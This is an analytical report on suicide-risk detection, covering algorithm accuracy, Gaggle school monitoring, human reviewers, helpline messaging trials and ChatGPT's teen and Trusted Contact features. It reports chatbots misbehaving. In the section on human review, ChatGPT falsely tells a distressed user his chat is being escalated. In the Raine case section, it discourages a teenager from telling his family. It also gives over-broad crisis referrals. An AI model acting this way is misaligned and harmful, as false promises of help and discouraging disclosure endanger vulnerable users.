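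The 6% also depends on the assumption that 0.7% of the patients die by suicide within a year, about 70 times the rate in the general population. If a platform used an equally good algorithm on the general public, about one flag in a thousand would be followed by a suicide within a year.

Study design explains some of the more impressive results in this field. Pooled sensitivity was 82% in studies that compared known cases of self-harm with a selected group of other people, but 46% in studies that followed whole groups. The choice of whom to include can make prediction look easier, as in the Reddit test, where half the people belonged to the target group.

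An algorithm can find real differences in risk and still be a poor basis for drastic action, as one example in the review shows. Among patients who had visited mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides over the next 90 days, nearly ten times their share of the group. Yet only about 0.3% of the flags were followed by a suicide in that period, and the other 52% of the suicides were among patients below the threshold.

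Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. They used the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), to measure how many times more likely an algorithm is to flag a true case than a non-case. The pooled ratios in their review were between 6.5 and 9.9. They judged that predictions would be clinically useful only with a ratio of at least 50 in groups where 6.5% or more have the outcome within a year, or at least 20 where 16% or more do. The software in the ChatGPT example has a ratio of 90, but it only has to recognise what somebody has already written, not predict what they will do.

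Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models, including some that used older statistical methods, and identified five that performed well on patients whose data the developers hadn't used. They point out that mental health services already judge risk when they allocate their limited resources, and that they rely mostly on clinicians' subjective impressions to do so. A tested model could make those judgements more consistent.

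Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Seyedsalehi and colleagues measured ranking, or how often a model scores a person who later harms themselves or dies higher than one who doesn't. The models got this right about 81% of the time in typical outside tests, compared with 50% for guessing. They also measured calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match what happens. A well-calibrated model might correctly estimate that a patient has a 2% chance of dying by suicide. That estimate could help a doctor plan care, but a rule that treated every such patient as an emergency would be wrong about 98 in 100 of them. A platform could reasonably use a good ranking to decide which messages its staff read first. But sending police is a yes-or-no decision, so Spittal and colleagues' figures are the relevant ones there.

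Neither review found much good research. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues rated every study that developed a model as high-risk. Only 14 of the 167 models had been tested externally. Developers trained 41 of the 167 on data in which cases were artificially common, and corrected for this afterwards in only one. Without that correction, a model's probabilities will tend to be too high, which is another reason not to read a score of 0.82 as an 82% chance.

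This evidence comes mainly from diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital visits. A company that claims to do better with recent messages would need to follow up what happened to the people it flagged and to those it didn't.

### False alarms in Lawrence and Vancouver

Journalists obtained the best-known figures from live systems through public records requests to school districts. The fullest account is of Lawrence, Kansas. *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that Lawrence paid more than $162,000 for a contract with Gaggle.

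Gaggle sorts what it finds into three levels, according to the Lawrence Journal-World article *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, published soon after the launch in November 2023. The software records minor violations, such as swearing, without sending an alert. "Questionable Content" triggers a non-urgent alert to school administrators, and a "Potential Student Situation", such as a warning sign of suicide or violence, triggers an immediate phone call, text and email. In the first few weeks, the software made 408 detections, of which 188 became alerts, nine of them urgent.

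Staff had expected alerts to be rare and felt overwhelmed, even though Gaggle was far more selective than the district's old keyword filter. The filter, which was still running, produced 546,572 detections over the same period. A district spokesperson said that most of these were false because the filter couldn't determine context. That is probably true, but nobody could have read them all to check whether a few were serious cases that Gaggle had missed.

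*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of a later ten-month period. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds of the more than 1,200 alerts in that period as non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

The two-thirds figure counts alerts, so one student may appear several times, and only some of the alerts concern suicide. In Owasso, Oklahoma, 281 of nearly 1,000 alerts in a school year were for suicide. School officials judged the alerts. They may have dismissed a student who was hiding something, and they had no reason to confirm a clinical diagnosis in the cases they took seriously.

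The figure also covers only the alerts that remained after screening by Gaggle's employees, who check flagged material before the company alerts a school. The software alone must have produced more false alarms. But most alerts at the launch were non-urgent, and a false alarm at that level may take an administrator only a few minutes to handle. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so some of the remaining third were probably very serious.

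District officials later changed Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts, so the figure is a poor guide to what happened afterwards. By the autumn of 2025 the district had dropped Gaggle and was replacing it with a competitor, ManagedMethods, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*.

Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, found that nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment, had a Gaggle alert between October 2023 and October 2024. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, about one in four students did. The principal's office called in one of them, a sophomore, over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative writing may explain some of the school's higher rate.

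This 10% is the share of students flagged and doesn't directly measure how many flags were wrong. It is close to the 10.3% of American adolescents who report serious thoughts of suicide in a year, but the two groups may not overlap much, because Vancouver's alerts also covered bullying and violence, and many students with suicidal thoughts never type them on a school laptop. Bryan and Lurye saw the screenshots behind the alerts because the district mistakenly released almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. More than 1,000 had been flagged for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The reporters described many alerts as serious and many others as false alarms, but gave no count of either.

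Neither district's figures show how many at-risk students the software missed. A false alarm annoys the student and leaves a record, but a missed case looks like any other unflagged account unless the student later attempts suicide.

### Whether a false alarm can still help

School officials in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that even false alarms are worthwhile. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at one of the high schools, said that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before and build a relationship. If she is right, it is too harsh to call two-thirds of the Lawrence alerts failures.

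The argument that false positives can still help people is strongest for near misses. A student who writes about feeling worthless but has no thoughts of suicide is a false positive if the system is meant to detect suicidal ideation, yet may still be glad that somebody asked. Another counsellor in the district said that families often don't know about a problem until the school contacts them. In nearby Highline, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing they would read what it flagged.

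This argument is much weaker for the 200 homework alerts. A student who has written an essay about *Romeo and Juliet* probably needs a counsellor no more than her classmates do. If talking to one helps her, the school could get the same benefit by inviting students in at random, without reading anyone's documents. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of employing one extra counsellor, so its results should be compared with what that counsellor would have achieved.

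False alarms also take up staff time. Two-thirds of the Lawrence alerts is about 800, and if each took half an hour to sort out, which is a guess, that would be 400 hours in ten months. School staff are already short of time. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher at RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that issuing more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. Staff also can't always have the friendly chat that Pierce describes. According to a Lawrence school board member, Kansas law requires a parent's consent before a mental health evaluation, so the district's mental health teams could do little about a flag for suicidal thoughts until they had talked to the parents.

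Being flagged, or fearing it, can change what students write and search for. The second Vancouver counsellor said that Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm but that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. In Owasso, a student, Zoe Reiland, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, because she was afraid of being called into the office. If a false alarm leads a student to hide what they write, the software may miss that student later, when the danger is real. A school that counts only the conversations that follow alerts will not notice these missed cases.

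The evidence on both sides is a handful of personal accounts, mostly from staff. A proper test would be to ask wrongly flagged students, some months later, whether the conversation helped and whether they would now go to a counsellor with a problem. Until someone does this, the argument that a flag may start a useful conversation is a reasonable defence of a gentle, private question from a counsellor, but a poor defence of a summons to the principal's office.

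A false alarm can do even less harm on a chatbot. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier that flags possible suicidal ideation, as well as fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm, in conversations with its chatbot, Claude. When a conversation is flagged, the user sees a banner pointing to helplines and other support. This also reaches people who are using fiction to describe their own situation. A novelist may find the banner irritating, but no one else learns of it, so the flag is a much better reason to show a banner than it would be to contact the novelist's family.

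### What the companies disclose

Lurye reports that monitoring companies closely guard information such as the rate of false alerts, so the public can see it only if schools keep track themselves. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, mostly did not. William Budington filed a records request with the district in 2024, and the replies, which appear in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, show that it had no records of any audit of the software's efficacy or bias. It could offer only a summary of how many alerts it had received in each category.

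The district forwarded the questions to Gaggle, which said it couldn't answer them fully because of intellectual property concerns. It pointed instead to two news stories and a survey in which 96% of Gaggle users said the product helped keep students safe from suicide or self-harm. Users in the same survey reported that their monitoring platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years.

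That last claim can't be right as a count of deaths prevented. At the American rate of about 17 suicides a year per 100,000 people aged 12 and over, we would expect 0.07 suicides among 200 people in two years. Most of the suicides that staff believed they had prevented would probably not have happened anyway. Staff may well have helped many distressed students, but their impressions can't replace a measured error rate.

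Chatbot companies publish more, but mostly about how well their chatbots reply to users at risk. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 followed the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that showed clear risk. Neither company's post gives the rates at which its separate monitoring software misses people in danger or flags people who are not. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact also omits these rates, although OpenAI acknowledges there that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Facebook's 2018 account of its classifier omitted them too.

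Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that develops guidance for the AI industry, writes that chatbots detect, evaluate and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether one company's alerts are more trustworthy than another's or whether a new version is better than the last.

Missed cases are harder to measure than false positives. A company can estimate its false positives from the cases that its reviewers already read, but missed cases are scattered among the unflagged users. In the ChatGPT example at the lower threshold, they are only about one in 6,600 of those users. Experts also disagree about difficult conversations. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a chatbot's response was desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, and they might disagree as much about who is at risk. These problems are a reason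 to publish estimates with wide margins of error rather than no estimates at all, particularly for false positives, which companies with human reviewers could count from their own records.

### Differences between groups

An average error rate can hide the fact that a system works well for some people and badly for others. EFF says that school monitoring software often disproportionately targets disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ young people. Whether the software flags a group more often is a separate question from whether it makes more mistakes about that group.

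If software flags LGBTQ students more often than other students, that does not prove it is biased, because LGBTQ students are more likely to have suicidal thoughts. Suppose a school has 1,000 LGBTQ students, of whom 20% have suicidal thoughts, and 1,000 other students, of whom 10% do. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for both groups. It flags 200 of the LGBTQ students, 160 of them correctly, and 125 of the others, 80 of them correctly. In both groups, it wrongly flags 5% of the students who have no suicidal thoughts.

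Now suppose the software also reacts to words such as "gay" or "transgender", and its specificity for LGBTQ students falls to 90%. It wrongly flags 80 of them instead of 40, and the share of their flags that are correct drops from 80% to 67%. This would be a real difference in error rates, and a school could detect it only by checking the outcomes of alerts separately for each group.

There is some evidence that monitoring software has reacted to such words. EFF studied GoGuardian using public records from several schools and found that false positives heavily outweighed correct flags. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the wrongly flagged pages included counselling and therapy sites and pages about LGBTQ+ issues. These results concern web pages, not suicide alerts, but they suggest that a student could set off the software by looking for support.

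Even when error rates are equal, the same mistake can harm some students more than others. Bryan and Lurye found at least six students in the Vancouver documents who were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an unsupportive family had learned their child was LGBTQ+ because of a Gaggle alert about self-harm. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle, partly because of this risk.

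The Lawrence and Vancouver figures do not separate alerts by race, language, disability or LGBTQ status. Lawrence told Budington that it had no examples of bias, but it also had no audits, so its answer is weak evidence that the software treats students equally. Research on patients has similar gaps. Only 6% of the models and outside tests that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed came from beyond North America, Europe and Australia, and 26 of the 29 outside tests used American data. That research gives developers little basis for assuming that a model will work as well in Lagos or Jakarta.

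These differences would be hard to measure, because a school or company would have to know which students are LGBTQ or disabled, and some of them have told nobody. The samples could also be too small. If about 400 of the Lawrence alerts were genuine and a group made up 5% of them, its results would rest on 20 alerts, too few to distinguish a moderate bias from chance. Companies that monitor millions of students could get usable estimates for the larger groups by combining results from students in many districts who volunteer to say which groups they belong to.

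## Human review of flagged messages

A human reviewer can catch some of the software's mistakes before they reach anyone's parents or the police. How many the reviewer catches depends on how much they can see, how long they have to read it and what they are allowed to do about it.

### What reviewers see and decide

Reviewers in Facebook's Community Operations department decide whether the writer of a post is at risk, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018). If so, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger looks imminent, the company may call the local authorities. By September 2018, its automated detection had led to more than 1,000 welfare checks.

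The reviewer can read friends' comments but can't tell from them whether anyone has already phoned the writer, whether the writer is alone or what the writer's doctor knows. Dan Muriello, an engineer on the project, said the team was only trying to get information to the right people quickly, not to make a diagnosis.

Reviewers' decisions also affect which posts their colleagues see later. Facebook's early model sent reviewers too many harmless posts to be useful, and it improved when engineers trained it on reported posts that reviewers had cleared. But reviewers' mistakes become training data too. If reviewers repeatedly clear a certain kind of veiled message, the software learns to give such messages low scores, and future ones may never reach a person.

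In school monitoring, an employee or contractor of the monitoring company often reads the flagged text first, and a school official then reads whatever the company passes on. The official may know that the class is studying *Romeo and Juliet* or that the student's father has just died. The company's reviewer usually knows neither and must decide from the text whether to wake a principal at night.

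That missing knowledge may help explain why school officials in Lawrence dismissed so many alerts that Gaggle's staff had already screened. Some of these alerts were probably not careless mistakes, since a company that would rather send ten unnecessary alerts than miss one student may tell its staff to pass on anything doubtful.

OpenAI set up human review to address threats to others rather than suicide risk. In August 2025, it described a small team, trained on its usage policies, that read the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others and could ban their accounts. Deciding whether someone has broken a rule is different from deciding whether they are in danger, and banning a suicidal person seems unlikely to help them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* treats the two cases differently, listing loss of access as a response to planned violence, and crisis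 resources and encouragement to seek help as the response to possible self-harm.

OpenAI has since added reviewers for self-harm cases, who decide whether to notify a parent or trusted contact and aim to do so within an hour. In a post about its dispute with the New York Times over user privacy, the company said it was developing encryption that would make chats inaccessible even to its own staff. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This would protect most users' privacy, but nobody could check the conversations that the software had passed over.

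Users have little way of knowing whether a person has read what they wrote. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Those who read a chat for this purpose don't necessarily assess it for risk.

A chatbot can also mislead users about whether anyone will review their messages. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the chats of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions for nearly a month in 2025. When Brooks asked to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and that his distress had triggered an internal flag. Brooks was not suicidal in this exchange, but the same false promise could endanger someone who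 was, because they might wait for help that nobody was sending.

### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later told it about his mental distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

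The family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in the teenager's chats for self-harm and that the company did not intervene (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, 2025). It also alleges that the software assigned more than 50% confidence to 181 of those flags and more than 90% to 23. These are allegations, not court findings.

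OpenAI has expressed its deepest sympathies to the family. According to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), the company argues that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context, and it has argued in court that Raine broke its terms of service. OpenAI does not dispute the number of flags in either argument.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. This likely explains why nobody stepped in. It is consistent with the complaint if the software scored Raine's messages but nobody was assigned to read the results. A reviewer who had read them would also have had few options, because OpenAI introduced alerts to parents only after his death and was still not referring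 self-harm cases to the police in August 2025.

The confidence figures measure how sure the software was that a message concerned self-harm, not how likely Raine was to die, but the pattern across his account is much stronger evidence than any one message. A reviewer might reasonably take a single message scored at 60% for a song lyric, but would be far less likely to do so if they saw that it was the 181st message above 50% from the same teenager. If OpenAI had sent a case to a reviewer only when the score passed 90%, a threshold that would spare its staff most false alarms, it would still have sent Raine's account for review 23 times.

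It is harder to say how unusual his record was, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts had 23 such messages. Some of those accounts may have belonged to novelists or to people asking about a friend. If there were only a few thousand such accounts, a small team could have read them all.

### How many reviewers a one-hour promise needs

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This doesn't necessarily contradict the one-hour aim OpenAI announced for trusted contact cases, since a team could meet that aim and still be far behind on everything else.

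A rough calculation of how many reviewers the work requires again starts from ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of risk. The other inputs are guesses.

- 0.15% of 1.2 billion is 1.8 million users a week, or about 257,000 a day.
- Suppose that only 1% of them have a trusted contact or a linked parent whom OpenAI could notify. That leaves about 2,570 cases a day.
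- At five minutes a case, reviewers need 214 hours of reading a day.
- If each person can read for six hours in a shift, 36 people must work each day. With two days off a week, the company has to employ about 50, and more to cover holidays and sickness.

This assumes one flag for each person and no false alarms. If half the flags were wrong, the company would need 100 reviewers. To review the cases of all 257,000 people a day, it would need about 5,000, even with no false alarms. A small team is therefore realistic only if nobody reads the conversations of most people who show explicit signs.

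Fifty reviewers would still regularly miss the one-hour target, because cases don't arrive evenly. Card notes that experts consider the early hours of the morning and Sundays common times for people to contemplate suicide. Suppose the team can read 107 cases an hour around the clock, just enough to cover the day's total, but 160 arrive in each of four busy hours at night. By the end of that period about 210 cases are waiting, and a new one waits two hours. The team has so little spare capacity that it needs the other 20 hours of the day to clear the backlog, and about half of the day's cases wait more than an hour.

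A permanent shortage is much worse because the delay keeps growing. If the team is a tenth too small, the backlog grows by about 257 cases a day, and after a week a new case waits about 19 hours. By then, a reviewer may be reading about an emergency that ended the day before.

A company with a backlog can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for flagging, spend less time on each case or, like Facebook, review the most urgent-looking cases first. Ranking is sensible, but it moves the delay to people with lower scores, including those who describe their distress indirectly. An average review time would not show these longer waits, so a company that promises review within an hour should publish the share of cases that meet that target and how long the slowest 5% take.

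### Training, deference and disagreement

Facebook and OpenAI both describe their reviewers as trained but say little about what the training involves. In its 2025 description, OpenAI mentions only training on its usage policies. A reviewer who decides whether to alert a parent needs other knowledge, such as how people talk about past suicide attempts and how to recognise a parent who might react violently. A few days of training could cover some of this, but it couldn't give the reviewer a clinician's experience or the chance to ask the user a question.

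Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 before reading the message may look for reasons to agree with it, especially when a hundred other cases are waiting. If this bias is strong, human review adds delay and reduces privacy without removing many errors.

The evidence from these systems on whether reviewers defer to the software is indirect and mixed. Facebook's reviewers rejected enough reports to give its engineers a useful set of counterexamples, but those reports came from users, so the reviewers had no machine score to defer to. Gaggle's reviewers passed on many alerts that schools then dismissed. They may have deferred to the software, but they may equally have lacked context or followed cautious instructions. A company could easily test for deference by hiding the score from reviewers in a random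 tenth of cases and comparing their decisions with those in the rest.

Reviewers will disagree about difficult cases even when they don't see a score. OpenAI's clinicians agreed about chatbot replies roughly three times in four. If reviewers agree only about as often, whether a parent gets a call about a borderline message will often depend on which reviewer is working that night.

A second reviewer can help, but the company has to choose what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer escalates 80% of real emergencies and 20% of false alarms, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, the team acts on only 4% of the false alarms, but also on only 64% of the emergencies. If either reviewer can escalate alone, the team acts on 96% of the emergencies and 36% of the false alarms. In practice the gains would be smaller, because both reviewers read the same fragment of text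 and will tend to misread it in the same way. It makes sense to require agreement for a response as drastic as sending police, when there is time, but one reviewer should be enough for a private message offering help.

### The toll on reviewers

The Pulitzer Center's investigation of the OpenAI team opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The best-known evidence of how such reading can affect people comes from an earlier group of workers in Kenya, who labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm from November 2021. Some of the passages described suicide, self-harm and child sexual abuse in graphic detail. All four workers who spoke to *Time* magazine said the work had left them "mentally scarred", and one had recurring visions, according to PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*.

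Four interviews can't show how common such harm is, and these workers were labelling examples to train software rather than deciding how to respond to a living person. Suicide reviewers may see less abuse material, but they have the different burden of knowing that the writer may still be alive and that a wrong decision could matter, and they may never learn what happened.

The Kenyan workers reportedly had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. A company that wants reviewers to decide carefully and stay healthy would have to set a slower pace and give them breaks and time on other work. If reviewers read for four hours a day instead of six, the team of 50 in the calculation would need to grow to 75.

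## Crisis messages and alerts to family, friends and schools

The mildest response to a flag is a message that only the user sees, such as Claude's banner or a crisis line number in a ChatGPT reply. A company can show these messages to many users without doing much harm, but they help only the people who act on them.

### Getting people to use a helpline

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to get more people to act. The trial used Koko, an anonymous peer-support app that Morris co-founded, where users describe something stressful and other users reply. Koko's software classifies each post as "crisis" or "not crisis". When its confidence is 95% or lower, three human moderators judge the post instead, taking just over a minute on average.

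Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 people who signed up over six weeks in 2017 to one of two versions of the app. Of these, 1,580 later wrote a post that Koko classified as a crisis, and the trial compared only them. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The 805 people in the control group then used the app as usual. Koko asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" also carried on as usual, and the rest saw a menu of common reasons for not contacting them, each with a short reply. Someone who was afraid that a helpline would send the police, for example, could read that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

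At least five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, or about one extra person for every 11 who got the longer version. But only 41% of participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23.

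Because Koko assigned people at random, the longer version probably made a difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from 3% to 46%, and all the results are self-reported. Only people who got the longer version were asked how likely they were to seek help, and the question alone may have prompted some of them to do so. Nobody measured whether suicidal thoughts or attempts became less common. The trial also can't show whether a list of helplines is better than nothing, since both groups saw one.

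The reasons people gave for not using a helpline are useful to anyone designing a crisis message. Among those who said they were unlikely to try one:

- 53% just wanted to chat.
- 43% didn't want anyone to call the police.
- 31% felt their thoughts were too intense.
- 20% didn't trust professionals.
- 14% didn't have a phone.

In both groups, about three times as many people reported using a text line as a phone hotline. A card that gives only a phone number leaves out the service that these mostly young users preferred.

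Koko also let people say that the software had misread them. About a third of those flagged said they weren't in crisis. Of these, 281 called the flag a mistake and 264 said they had written about somebody else. This is a simple way to catch false alarms, and few other systems in this report offer a similar option. But a company shouldn't assume that every denial is true. Of the people who called the flag a mistake and answered the later questions, 41% said they had since used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspected that some had denied being in crisis for the same reasons that people avoid helplines, such as fear of the police. It seems sensible to keep the helpline number on the screen after a denial.

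Some services offer more than a crisis line's number. Koko put three courses on Tumblr, each taking five to eight minutes. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, compared users' hopelessness, self-hate and desire to stop self-harming before and after a course. The study had no randomised control group, so it can't separate the effect of a course from the way distress often eases by itself. Allan, Khazem and colleagues ran a randomised trial of crisis planning by chat, in which young people work out what to do when suicidal thoughts return. The trial divided 51 adolescents among three kinds of session, which was far too few to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

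A larger French trial will test whether conversations with a professional help young people with suicidal thoughts. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIOS, a service whose nurses and psychologists talk to young people through Facebook Messenger. The staff assess the risk, offer counselling and gradually encourage the person to accept ordinary care. The researchers plan to randomly assign 386 people aged 18 to 25 with recent suicidal thoughts to either ELIOS or a list of places to get help, then compare the intensity of their suicidal thoughts three months later.

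The team had recruited 375 participants by December 2025 and expects to publish in early 2027. A good result would strongly support paying clinicians to answer messages, but everyone in the trial contacted ELIOS themselves, and people flagged by software may be less willing to talk.

### Deaths after the launch of 988

A crisis message can't do much good if the helpline doesn't work. In July 2022, the United States replaced its ten-digit suicide hotline number with 988 and added more than $1.5 billion to expand its crisis centres. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports on a study of what followed, which Patel, Liu and Jena published as a letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that April.

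Researchers used death records going back to 1999 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. They projected 39,901 deaths. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer.

Several checks support a link with 988. Among people aged 65 and over, who are less likely to use the line, suicides were only 4.5% below the projection. Deaths from cancer, which a helpline shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly. Suicides among young people didn't fall comparably in England, where there was no similar helpline change. Leaving the pandemic years out of the earlier trend made no real difference to the results.

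The comparison between states suggests that much of the fall in suicides among young people had causes other than the rise in answered calls. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, by 146%, suicides among young people were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten where calls rose least, by 24%, suicides were still 10.6% below it. A straight line through those two points puts suicides about 9% below the projection in a state where calls didn't rise at all, though two points are too few to establish a trend. Patel and colleagues themselves raise growing awareness of mental health and wider access to treatment as possible causes. And if deaths among young people were about to level off anyway, the projection was too high and the fall looks larger than it was.

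The study is still encouraging for companies that refer people to 988. But it is observational and covers everyone who might have used the line, so it can't show how many lives, if any, a referral card in an app has saved.

The crisis lines that these messages recommend can also get worse. According to AJMC, current funding is probably too low to meet demand in nearly half of US states. In July 2025 the federal government closed the 988 option that connected young LGBTQ+ people, who had accounted for about 10% of contacts, with specially trained counsellors. A gay teenager who follows ChatGPT's advice to call 988 can still reach a counsellor, but can no longer ask for one with that training.

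### Crisis resources in chatbot replies

A chatbot's reply can do more than a card because it can respond to what the person wrote. How well it does this seems to depend on the length of the conversation. In late 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, worked with a laboratory at Stanford Medicine to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that they usually answered single, clear messages well but became much less reliable in long conversations, where they missed hints and got distracted.

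A newer test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, covers ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users it knows or believes to be aged 13 to 17. According to the institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three psychiatrists first read 390 messages about mental health and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then sent the messages from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's replies to those 201 messages that offered each kind of help.

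| Messages and type of help | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 messages: crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| All 201 messages: hotline, named type of professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| All 201 messages: encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Suicide and self-harm: crisis hotline | 88% | 77% |
| Depression: crisis hotline | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis: crisis hotline | 64% | 32% |
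| Substance use: crisis hotline | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders: crisis hotline | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult more often than before, which may partly make up for the fall in hotline referrals. A depressed 13-year-old might benefit more from telling a parent or seeing a doctor than from calling a crisis line. But the fall occurred in replies to messages that the psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. For suicide and self-harm, 12% of replies offered no hotline, professional or medical resource, both before and after the launch.

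ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually all its replies to these messages contained at least one, such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did. Asking fewer questions gives up one of a chatbot's main advantages over a human reviewer, because the answer to "Are you safe right now?" can help to distinguish an emergency from an old memory or a line of fiction.

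Replies became about half as long, which probably helps someone in distress. But on the same messages, their reading level rose from about the eighth grade to nearly the tenth, which is above the usual level for a 13-year-old.

The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences. It also didn't measure how closely its testers agreed when scoring replies. Disagreements between testers could explain a small change, such as the one from 77% to 74%, but hardly the steep drop in hotline referrals for depression.

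Too many referrals can also be a problem. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to 30 messages about ADHD, none of which warranted one. A teenager who sees a helpline after asking about homework and concentration may ignore it later when they need it.

### Trusted Contact

Unlike the responses described so far, an alert involves someone else even if the user does nothing, so it matters more who receives it, what it contains and whether the user agreed to it. Trusted Contact, the ChatGPT feature for adults that OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, has more safeguards for the user than most alerts. The user chooses the contact, who must accept the role, and ChatGPT warns the user before reviewers decide whether to send an alert. The alert leaves out the transcript, asks the contact to check in with the user and links to advice on how to have that conversation. The user can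 change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Telling the user first has two advantages. A woman who learns that ChatGPT may write to her sister can call her sister herself, which is probably an easier conversation than one that starts with an automated message. If the software has misread a short story, she can also warn her sister to expect a false alarm. But someone determined to avoid help gets the same notice, and may remove the contact or stop using ChatGPT before anyone steps in. That risk seems worth accepting in a scheme that depends on people choosing to join, because few would nominate anyone if they expected ChatGPT to write to that person without warning.

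Advance agreement also respects what some people at risk have asked for. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told NPR about focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts. They wanted to choose, while thinking clearly, someone to turn to when the thoughts became overwhelming. Whiteside tried the set-up and found it quite simple, though she thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

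Users also have to know that Trusted Contact exists, which is a bigger obstacle. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account on her phone wasn't told either. When asked about the feature, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested that it might belong to another app, and acknowledged it only when Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers.

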